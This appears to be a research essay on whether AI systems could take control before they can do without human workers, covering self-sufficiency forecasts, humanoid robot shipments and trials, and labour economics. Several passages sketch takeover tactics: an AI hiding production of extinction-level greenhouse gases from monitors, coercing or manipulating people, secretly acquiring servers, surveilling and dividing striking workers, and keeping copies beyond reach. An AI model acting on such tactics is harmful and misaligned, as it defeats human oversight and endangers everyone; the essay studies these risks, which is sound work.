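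Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that the AI systems would first have to keep their computers running. Equipment wears out, so robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the computers. The AI systems could make more copies of themselves for a while by rewriting their software to run on fewer chips, but only up to a limit. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and ways to cope with pollution from their factories and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks all this would eventually require science far beyond what people know now.

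Cotra's milestone depends on how widely companies have deployed AI and robots as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people were still running the power stations when everyone died, the AI might not get robots into place before the electricity failed. Cotra expects the delay between capability and deployment to be short, perhaps a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work.

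An AI that killed everyone too early would destroy itself too, but it would not need to meet Cotra's full definition of self-sufficiency to survive. An AI with a few thousand working robots and a good stock of spare parts might keep some of its computers running while it built the rest of what it needed. AI could therefore become able to survive human extinction somewhat earlier than forecasts of full self-sufficiency suggest.

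An AI that did not care about its own survival would need robots less. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes industrial greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. Human workers could make the gases if the AI hid the purpose from them and from international monitors. Vermeer considers this immensely hard, and his team still thought an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed. But much of the work would come before the collapse, when people could still do it.

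AI could control people without meeting any of these requirements. Cotra thinks it could keep control while people still did key physical tasks, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She also points out that AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "takeover" differently. He writes in *Import AI 462* (2026) that "true takeover requires human redundancy", and he treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. The disagreement is partly about what "takeover" means. If it means that AI can ignore people entirely, then it can't happen until AI can do without them. But rulers can control people they depend on. Every government in history has depended on its subjects' labour,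 and many have ruled without consulting them.

### When AI might stop needing people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee, in his conversation with her, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

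Lee bases his forecast mostly on the cost and reliability of robots. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also takes seriously the possibility that tiny self-replicating machines will come before capable robots. Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades.

A second post by Cotra, *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), describes what the years before self-sufficiency might be like. Cotra observes that if people stopped working in any major industry today, its output would fall to zero, because even very productive machines such as combine harvesters need people to run them. Cotra says that machines reach *adequacy* in an industry when they can keep it going without people, however badly. They reach *parity* when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and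 *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Machines have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

She applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything physical needed to make and run AI. In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy. She guessed that parity would come a couple of years later and supremacy a year after that. Production would come later, and Planned Obsolescence says that stage depends mainly on deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate.

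There would be a period between the two when AI was better than people at research but still needed them to dig, wire and repair. Cotra expects this period to last a few years, but Lee's views allow for a much longer one. According to Cotra, Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years but lacked enough bodies. If that happened, and self-sufficiency arrived at his median date, AI would still depend on human labor for forty years after it became intelligent enough to run everything.

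On this view, slow progress in robotics is only partly reassuring. It would delay the point at which AI could kill everyone without endangering itself, and give people more time to find and correct AI systems with the wrong goals. But if AI could rule through people, it could still take control during that time.

### How many people AI would need

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker ones would be more useful to governments. The most important is the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. She guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. She argues that the risk is very different at a million people than at a thousand, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" might be enough.

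Lee doubts that the number of people could fall so low while AI still needed any, because their remaining work would be so scattered. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI relied on 10,000 sites, each so automated that it needed only one person on duty. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people working normal shifts, so the sites would need about 50,000 people, and a thousand people could staff only about 200 of them.

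Lee also objected, more cleverly, that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use bad robots. They might break down every week, but the AI could keep repairing or replacing a thousand of them. If so, the AI would not depend on a thousand people for long, because it would hardly need them by then. That is a reason to doubt that Cotra's scenario would last, but it is hardly comforting, and the objection is much weaker if the AI needed 100,000 people.

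The number is also hard to define. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, found it difficult to separate the chips and energy that AI uses from the rest of the economy, because engineers at chip factories need food and the farmers who grow it need tractors. The number also depends on the period considered. An AI with a warehouse full of spare chips could run for years without any chip factories, but it could not run for a week without its power stations.

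We can still work out roughly what would change as the number fell. The figures of 30 million, 100,000 and 1,000 are illustrations, not estimates.

If AI needed 30 million people, that would be about one person in every 270, spread across dozens of countries whose governments don't trust each other. An AI could not recruit them individually or keep them under guard. It would have to rely on them to come to work for the usual reasons, so it would have to leave most of the ordinary economy in place, including the shops, schools and hospitals their families use. The work would be visible, though most of the workers might not know it kept an AI in power. The AI could easily replace those who resigned, as employers do now, but it would struggle if a large country ordered its whole workforce to stop.

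A workforce of 100,000 is small enough that, if the work was concentrated enough, a few companies might employ everyone and one government might be able to protect every site. An AI that controlled that government would have much less to fear from other governments. Inspectors could still find the sites, but fewer workers would be there to notice something wrong and report it.

If the AI needed only 1,000 workers, it could choose them. It would need one willing person in eight million, and could look for people who admired it, needed money or had something to hide. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $1 billion, which many companies could afford. The same pay for 30 million people would cost $30 trillion, around a quarter of the world's annual output. A thousand people could also live together somewhere remote, where nobody else would know what they were doing.

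How easily the AI could replace any of these people depends on what they have to know. Cotra asks whether the remaining workers would need expertise, or whether the AI could tell them what to do. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), expects AI to direct people this way long before it directs capable robots. He tried something similar when he put a music app in Apple's Mac App Store. An AI coding assistant worked out the steps, changed the software and told him which buttons to press, while he recorded a demonstration video and registered as a developer. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt. He doubts he could have achieved that without AI.

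Wiring a house is much harder than pressing buttons on a website, and mistakes are more dangerous, but Kaufman argues that most people can't do an electrician's job because they lack the knowledge, and that apprentices already learn by having an expert tell them what to do. He thinks novices following instructions could do 90 percent of the work in some trades if professionals handled the rest. Licensing laws would slow this down, so he expects it to start with unlicensed work such as repairing heating and air conditioning.

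If Kaufman is right, the total number of workers could stay high while most of them became easy to replace, and counting only the total would miss this change. Suppose AI needed 100,000 people and a tenth of their work still took expertise. It would depend on roughly 10,000 specialists and could find the other 90,000 almost anywhere.

The protection against extinction also weakens well before the number of people an AI needs falls to zero. An AI that needs 30 million people has a reason to keep them alive, along with everyone they depend on, but one that needs a thousand has a reason to keep only a thousand. Vermeer estimates that restoring the species would take a few thousand survivors, so an AI could still need people after it could kill nearly all of them without endangering itself.

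### What a dependent AI would do with its power

One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* said that an AI that could persuade anyone but could not run civilisation would get people to deploy the robots it lacked. The reader added that, ironically, much the same would probably happen if developers really had made AI safe, except that the AI would not take over at the end.

That remark is a reason to doubt that robot production would give people warning of a takeover. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. They might catch an AI that secretly rented servers or diverted equipment. But if companies were buying millions of robots because they were profitable, and governments were encouraging them, an AI that wanted the robots for its own reasons would not need to act secretly.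 Lee's count of humanoid robots would show that people were becoming replaceable, but not whether this was cause for alarm.

The reader's answer also makes robotics a weaker limit on when AI could do without people, because an AI that already had enough power over people could speed up robotics. A government can remove some of the obstacles Lee describes, such as thin profits and slow permits, by spending money and changing rules. Other obstacles, such as motors wearing out, would still need engineering work. Stalin made the atomic bomb an urgent priority in 1945 and had American designs from spies, but the first successful Soviet test wasn't until 1949. An AI that ruled through people would probably get its robots sooner than Lee expects, but it would still have to wait for some of the engineering.

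An AI might not be in a hurry to replace human workers. It would want to stop depending on them as soon as possible if it saw a threat from a revolt or a rival AI, but otherwise it could let them keep working for as long as they were cheaper than robots. They would then stop being useful at the point Cotra calls supremacy in AI production, when human workers are no longer worth the cost of their food. If AI had taken control before then, people would have no say in what happened to them afterwards.

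## How slow robotics is, and whether AI will speed it up

If an AI ruled through people, how long it would have to wait for robots would depend partly on how good robots already are. Lee's warning sign, a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, appeared in 2026. But most of the new robots entertain people, greet visitors or help train other robots, and few do work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do.

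### What robots do now

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them between July and September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which cites the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* put the 2025 total at 16,000.

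Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. In *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, Tao and Zhang (2026) describe a Chinese industry report that puts the figure above 40,000 for China alone. The counts may differ because they use different definitions of a humanoid. By either of the lower counts, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

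More than 60 percent of the robots in Counterpoint Research's half-year count were used for entertainment, research or recording data to train other robots, and another 19 percent served or guided customers. Only 13 percent went to factories and 5 percent to warehouses, about 4,000 machines in total. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, considers most humanoids "performative rather than functional", as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. Many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, which wanted the robots for power plants and data centres as well as shows.

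Price is part of the problem. Morgan Stanley estimates that the average humanoid cost $46,000 in 2025, though some Chinese models sold for less than $6,000. The start-up Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for a humanoid with finely controlled hands. It said it could deliver 5,000 this year if it got the orders, but it had made only a few hundred by June. Investors and analysts who spoke to Chan think the industry can already build more humanoids than customers want. A cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner along with its robot, which folds clothes and changes bin bags.

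The best evidence of robots doing paid work comes from machines that look nothing like people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, assesses robots' abilities task by task and separates laboratory demonstrations from commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks books, bottles and bags of sweets out of storage pods at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle something. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Rivière and Denain conclude from interviews with roboticists that robots like these succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

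In other areas, robots could do much more in demonstrations than in practical work. A humanoid made by the company Figure sorted parcels for an hour in an uncut video, with about 95 percent accuracy but at a quarter of a worker's speed. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but nobody showed that it could unlock a different door. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was holding planks in place while a person drove in the screws. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. They are less worried about speed, because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

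Humanoids have started to do some factory work. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that one of Figure's robots has logged more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, or about seven months of full-time work for a person. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to car and electronics makers, expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, up from an original plan of 2,000 to 3,000.

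### Bodies or control software

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra asks whether they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains" and suspects the problem is mostly the brains, meaning the software that controls the robots. Lee puts more weight on the bodies. Besides hands and repairs, he mentions batteries, which may run a prototype for only an hour or two on a charge. The answer affects how suddenly robots could become more useful, because a company can send better software to every robot it has sold, but somebody has to manufacture and fit better hands.

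One way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software is to have a person operate the robot by remote control (teleoperation). The company Positronic Robotics did this in PhAIL, a trial in which a robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. *Introducing PhAIL* reports that people moved 1,331 items an hour with their bare hands and 330 when they operated the arm remotely. The best AI model moved 64 an hour and needed help about every four minutes.

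Working through the remote-controlled arm therefore made people four times slower, and replacing the person with software made the arm another five times slower. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses a measure that also penalises failed attempts, and by that measure the best software was about seven times slower than the remote operator. At 64 items an hour, a robot working 20 hours a day would move about as many items as a person moves by hand in one hour. With software as good as the remote operators, it would move 6,600 items a day, or about 60 percent of what a person could move by hand in an eight-hour shift.

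*RoboDojo* (2026) found an even wider gap on harder tasks. Ten models controlled two-armed robots in 18 tasks, such as plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen, after training on 100 demonstrations of each. The best model succeeded in 23 of its 180 attempts, or 12.8 percent. Experienced people operating the same arms succeeded every time. In a related set of simulated tasks, when a model failed to line up a key with a lock, it often carried on with the motion of inserting it. One model that did well in familiar scenes lost 93 percent of its score when the researchers changed things like the lighting, background and clutter.

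These results support Cotra's view, at least for work at a table. Neither trial included Figure's or Google DeepMind's own robot models. Those models might have done better, but if they had, that would also suggest that better software can get more out of existing arms. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld, so a good enough brain can make up for a crude hand.

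The researchers chose tasks that the arms could do, so the human operators' perfect score doesn't show that the same arms could wire a house. The operators also know from a lifetime of touching things how a plug feels as it goes in, and can guess what is happening from the picture. Their success therefore doesn't refute Brooks's argument about touch. Collier, the interviewer, mentioned that other sensors might make up for missing touch, much as laser sensors on driverless cars make up for what cameras miss.

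There is less evidence about wear, and it supports Lee. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) describes a robot that played tabletop games for long stretches. Hardware problems, such as a gripper closing unevenly, caused 11 of its 20 failures, and errors in perception or reasoning caused the other nine. Hardware errors became more common after about five and a half hours of continuous work, which is less than a normal shift. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a humanoid researcher recalls that breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs often shaped the experiments. Poor software may make this problem hard to see. A robot that needs help every four minutes will frustrate its owner long before its motors wear out, but once the software improves, the motors could become the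 main limit.

A better test would have skilled people do a whole job, such as a maintenance technician's, by controlling a robot for several months. If they managed, the body would be good enough and only the software would be missing. Researchers could also repeat the *RoboDojo* tasks with each new model on the same arms. Cotra would be right about those tasks if success rose from 13 to 80 percent, and Lee and Brooks would be right if it stalled until somebody fitted touch sensors or better hands. To assess durability, researchers would need robot makers to publish how many hours their machines run between repairs and what the repairs cost. Cotra also wants to know whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great robot hand. If so, the obstacle is that nobody has had a good reason to spend the money, and better software would provide one.

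### How long it would take to build enough robots

Suppose somebody had a humanoid worth buying and manufacturers only had to make more of them. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. To reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world produces, output would have to double about 11 times:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 50,000) = log₂(2,000) ≈ 11

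How long that takes depends on the time between doublings. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling about every 14 months.

| Time per doubling | Years to reach 100 million a year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (growth from 2025 to 2026) | about 7 | 2033 |
| 1 year | 11 | 2037 |
| 14 months (implied by IDC's forecast) | 13 | 2039 |
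| 2 years | 22 | 2048 |

The time needed to reach 100 million robots a year depends much less on the starting figure than on the growth rate. From an illustrative 20,000 a year, output would have to double about 12.3 times, which would take about 12 years at one doubling a year and about 25 at one every two years. Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in 2026 differ, but only by enough to change the answer by a year or two at most, unless growth is slow. Growth in 2026 is a poor guide to the long run because it started from a very small number and came largely from demand for dancing robots and training data, which will not support sales of 100 million machines a year.

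Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use roughly matches the table's figures for a doubling every one or two years, so he isn't predicting unusually slow growth. He thinks that period hasn't started, because nobody has built the prototype.

### Whether AI would shorten the wait

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could greatly speed up the design and production of robots. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it calls the piece a rough research note. The note argues that once AI can do the thinking, robots can build factories that build more robots, and each generation makes the next one faster. It describes three stages of this growth.

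In the first stage, AI plans whole factories and directs human workers, much as in Cotra's earpiece scenario. Forethought guesses that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. It also expects the number of manual workers to double, because office workers would have lost their jobs to AI. Multiplying these and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output, without better robots. The second stage begins when robots take over the physical work and can collectively make copies of themselves. In the third, microscopic machines do the building. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks machines might eventually multiply as quickly.

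For the second stage, the note estimates how quickly robot numbers could double at first, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to run it. One method starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If it made only more buildings and machines, it could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

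The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought then allows for the cost of building new factories quickly, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and for cheaper AI labour, which shortens it to about one year. The note isn't entirely consistent, because its appendix ends by suggesting "a few years".

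Growth would then accelerate, because products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If annual output doubled in the first year and the pace doubled after every three doublings, the 11 doublings in the table would take five and a half years instead of 11.

All of this assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the trials show that it can't yet. The second calculation also assumes that the robot has a very good body. In PhAIL, even human operators moved items only a quarter as fast with the arm as with their hands. At that speed, a robot working around the clock would do $30,000 worth of work a year and would take more than three years to pay back $100,000, if it lasted that long. Cheaper robots or better arms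 would shorten the payback time, but someone has to develop them first.

Besides more robot factories, doubling the number of robots every year would require doubling the supply of motors, bearings, batteries and chips, and eventually of metal and electricity. Forethought acknowledges that any part of this supply chain that expanded slowly and had no substitute could hold back the rest. If a new mine took five years to open, a shortage of its metal could last for years however good the robots were at digging. Other countries would also struggle to add robots quickly if China stopped exporting them, because Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026.

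Permits are another source of delay. A switch that cuts the power can make an ordinary factory robot safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested bringing a humanoid to a balanced standstill instead. The researchers cut the robot's communications 12 times, in four different ways, and it stopped within 1.3 seconds each time. They could not calculate the system's overall probability of dangerous failure, which they could do for a machine with a power switch. AI could help with the engineering and the paperwork, and a government that badly wanted robots could relax its rules.

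New robot parts need physical testing, which no government can waive. An AI might design a better elbow motor in an afternoon, but somebody would have to build it and run it to learn how long it lasts. Engineers can test a thousand motors at once and overload them to make them fail sooner. That would reveal many faults within weeks, but some problems appear only with age, and a company that didn't wait for them to appear might have to replace millions of elbows.

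These obstacles would do little to delay Forethought's first stage, because it relies on human workers, who don't need safety certification. Forethought expects AI to master thinking work before robots master physical work, partly because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, whereas building millions of robots takes years. If robots arrive later than Forethought hopes, people will spend longer doing physical work under the direction of AI.

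## Whether being needed as workers keeps people in control

If AI masters desk work long before robots master physical work, employers will still need people to lay cables, drive lorries and nurse the sick. These workers might earn a great deal, but that would not necessarily give them any say over how the world is run, because a government or an employer can pay people generously and still ignore what they want.

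### What physical workers would earn

Their pay would depend partly on whether cognitive and physical work are complements or substitutes. Two kinds of work are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other. Architects and bricklayers are complements, because extra designs are of little use without extra bricklayers to build them. Two things are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, as video calls can for business trips.

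Economists often use one formula for both possibilities. A simple version is:

Y = (0.5·C^r + 0.5·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the economy's output, C is the amount of cognitive work and L is the amount of physical labour. The number r is always below 1, and the higher it is, the more easily one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose C and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then raises C to 100, but L stays at 1 because robots haven't improved.

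If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute, with r = −1, output doesn't quite double:

Y = (0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1)^(−1) = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 1.98

Even an infinite amount of cognitive work would raise it only to 2. If they are easy to substitute, with r = 0.5, output grows thirtyfold:

Y = (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √1)² = 5.5² = 30.25

Economists usually work out who gets the income by assuming competitive markets, where employers bid against each other until an extra hour of work earns what it adds to output. Each kind of work then receives a share of income equal to its share of the sum inside the brackets. Physical labour's share is 0.5 ÷ 0.505, or about 99 percent, when r is −1, and 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9 percent, when r is 0.5.

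Physical workers earn more with a 9 percent share of income than with a 99 percent share, because the economy is so much bigger. They earned 0.5 before AI arrived, and end up with 1.96 if they are hard to replace and 2.75 if they are easy to replace. A fuller model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also has wages rising slightly while workers' share of income falls. In its main simulation, 10 percent more AI raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by 1.38 percent.

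In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) gives an example of money going to work that machines do badly. Machines harvest corn so cheaply that it sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for transport, processing and stocking shelves.

Economists disagree about how easily cognitive work can replace physical work, which they usually measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. A lower elasticity means that replacement is harder. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate that if AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and this work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent. In their model, nearly all income goes to workers in the long run if there are even a few tasks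 that machines can't do, and nearly all goes to the owners of machines if there are none. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, considers elasticities from 0.5 to 10 and thinks the higher values are more likely. At 10, physical labour in the worked example would receive less than 2 percent of income. Barnett's main evidence is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers began working from home and output fell by only about 9 percent. But he acknowledges that many of those jobs may already have been suitable for remote work. Plumbers and nurses kept going out to work, so the pandemic is weak evidence on whether more desk work could make up for having fewer of them.

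The worked example also holds the number of physical workers fixed, but office workers who lost their jobs would look for physical ones. Doubling L in the formula lowers the wage only from 1.96 to 1.92 when r is −1, because the formula leaves out the tools and vehicles that workers would have to share. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, include them. They estimate that about 30 percent of American workers do physical jobs, counting those who need to use their feet or legs, and use an elasticity of 0.6. In their main simulation, wages rise at first as AI makes everyone more productive, then fall as people crowd into physical jobs.

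That fall is only a possibility. Kording and Marinescu chose some of their inputs to illustrate wages rising and then falling. When they gave physical work more weight in the economy, wages rose throughout. Wages also rose and then levelled off when the amount of AI doubled every six months. Doubling the stock of physical equipment helped workers too, though the owners of that equipment might gain more than the people using it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that equipment such as computers and robots will become the main limit on growth once AI can replace human thinking.

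Workers could lose their income later, once machines can do physical tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that if computers can do all the work that growth depends on, wages will settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds physical tasks that need ten million times as much computing power as mental ones. In Bara's example, computers take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates workers receive half of all income, and afterwards almost none. Bara's example assumes that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year, computers would take over physical work after about 27 years.

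These wage forecasts assume that employers compete for workers, and an AI that controlled most employers would not have to outbid anyone. After plague killed at least a third of England's people in 1348 and 1349, the surviving labourers asked for more money, and Parliament ordered them to work for their old wages. Wages rose anyway, partly because landlords broke the law to attract each other's workers. In much of eastern Europe, lords later dealt with scarce labour by forbidding peasants to leave.

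### Why rulers bargain with people they need

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that this need spreads power through society. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that everyone has labour to sell and nobody can take it away from them. A ruler can lock up an electrician, but would lose the electrician's work by doing so.

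Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which the rich and powerful no longer depend on everyone else and have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. In this scenario, ending that dependence requires both capable AI and humanoid robots. Without the robots, the rich and powerful would still need builders, drivers and infantry, and would have reason to keep these workers healthy, trained and willing to work. This is the best argument that slow robotics protects people's power as well as their lives.

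How much people are protected by being needed as workers depends on the same r as before. If all the physical workers in the worked example went on strike, output would fall to zero with r at −1, but by only 17 percent with r at 0.5. Before AI, the same strike would have cut output by 75 percent even with r at 0.5. So if AI can easily make up for missing physical work, it could make these workers five times richer while taking away most of their leverage. The government would also need them less as taxpayers, because they would earn only 9 percent of the country's income.

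Strikes have helped to bring down governments. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which deprived the Shah's government of much of its income. The Shah left the country in January 1979. *Striking it Free* (2017), a study of organised labour in protest movements, draws on the theory that a movement is more likely to win major concessions quickly if it includes organisations the state partly depends on.

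Broader evidence also suggests that refusing to cooperate can work. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or free territory between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns were far more successful, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. Chenoweth told Tech Policy Press that over the last 125 years, movements using methods such as go-slows and staying at home have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones.

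But people who put pressure on a government don't always gain power themselves. Iran's new rulers suppressed the workers' councils that had formed during the revolution. Benjamin Jones thinks the English farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 increased the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832. That law gave the vote to middle-class men, though, and most farm labourers didn't get it until 1884.

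### Why people often keep working

Workers have to refuse together, which is hard even when they all want the same thing. Suppose a successful strike would be worth $20,000 to each of 1,000 workers. Each striker loses $2,000 in pay and raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, for an expected gain of $20,000 ÷ 1,000 = $20. Someone who cared only about money would stay at work and hope that everyone else went on strike. Unions try to solve this with strike pay, loyalty and disapproval of those who keep working.

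Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, treat the need for solidarity against powerful opponents as obvious but note that few researchers have tried to measure its effect. The law can also make striking harder, but it doesn't always prevent strikes. Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, points out that American workers went on strike a century ago despite massive legal repression.

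An AI that employed the 1,000 workers could make it harder for them to organise. It could read their messages, identify the organisers and dismiss them. It could also offer each undecided worker a private bonus, negotiating separately with hundreds of people in one evening, which a human manager can't do.

Rulers can also respond to their dependence on workers by coercing them. Plantation owners in the American South relied on enslaved people for most of their income but gave them no say in government. They organised armed patrols, and many states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read. Bales's point that an AI with weaknesses would have more reason to want power over people applies here, because the more an AI needed human workers, the more it would gain by preventing them from leaving.

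Civil resistance has recently become less effective, although governments still depend on people. Peace Magazine reports Chenoweth's finding that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 have succeeded, along with 8 percent of violent ones. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The figures cover different groups of movements, so they aren't directly comparable. Governments in the 2010s needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers about as much as they had a generation earlier, so a loss of dependence can't explain the decline.

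More brutality doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006, but mass killings of nonviolent protesters have become less common. Chenoweth suspects that governments have become better at politics. The methods Chenoweth has identified include keeping elites loyal and infiltrating and dividing the opposition (Waging Nonviolence, 2017). In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth also blames changes in the movements themselves.

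AI could help with much of this. It could search millions of messages for signs of disloyalty, or run fake activists who start quarrels within a movement. An Ash Center workshop report attributes part of the decline to autocratic governments' use of new technology, and warns that democracy movements may fall further behind because they have been slow to adopt AI. Hadshar has some hope that AI will help large numbers of people coordinate, which could make the majority more powerful. She also worries that the same tools could help coup plotters.

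### Which workers would keep their leverage

Replacing desk workers doesn't require better robots. If AI automates cognitive work first, they will lose their leverage first, including many of the people best placed to obstruct an abuse of power. An official can refuse to draft an illegal order, an accountant can refuse to hide a payment, and either can tell a journalist.

Some professionals would keep their leverage because they have to work in person. Kording and Marinescu count surgeons, classroom teachers and courtroom lawyers as physical workers. But people would miss some physical workers much sooner than others. A hairdressers' strike would still be only a nuisance after months, whereas a strike by power station technicians could shut down data centres within days.

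A few technicians could therefore have a lot of leverage. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain and points out that damaging one weak link can be very costly. He worries about criminals using AI to hack banks or laboratories, but strikers at one weak link could also halt a great deal of production. However, an AI could buy off or replace a small group more easily than a large one.

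Rare skills don't always protect strikers. About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept most flights going.

If Kaufman is right about novices following an AI's instructions, striking electricians would also be competing with almost anyone who had steady hands and needed a job. Physical workers might still receive most of the income, but they would have leverage only if so much of the population went on strike that the AI could not find enough replacements.

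Human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, but this protection could disappear sooner than the need for electricians, because an armed drone doesn't need dexterous hands. A ruler might not have to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those troops could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

### Striking against an AI

Workers who can win concessions from an employer may still be unable to take control from an AI that runs it. Suppose an AI secretly runs an electricity company, and the company's technicians strike for a 50 percent pay rise. The AI agrees because it needs electricity more than money, and it remains in control. It could also give the technicians shorter hours, safer equipment and a better pension without giving up any of the decisions it cares about.

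To take back control, the technicians would have to know that an AI was in charge and demand that it give up power. The AI would have good reason to refuse. If people lost influence through gradual disempowerment instead, there might be no AI with that power to give up.

If technicians knew an AI was in charge, they could threaten to cut off its electricity. Data centres often have only enough backup diesel for a day or two, so this would be a serious threat. But copies of the AI might be running in other countries, beyond the technicians' reach. The technicians would also have to find a way to cut power to the data centres without also cutting it to hospitals and their own homes.

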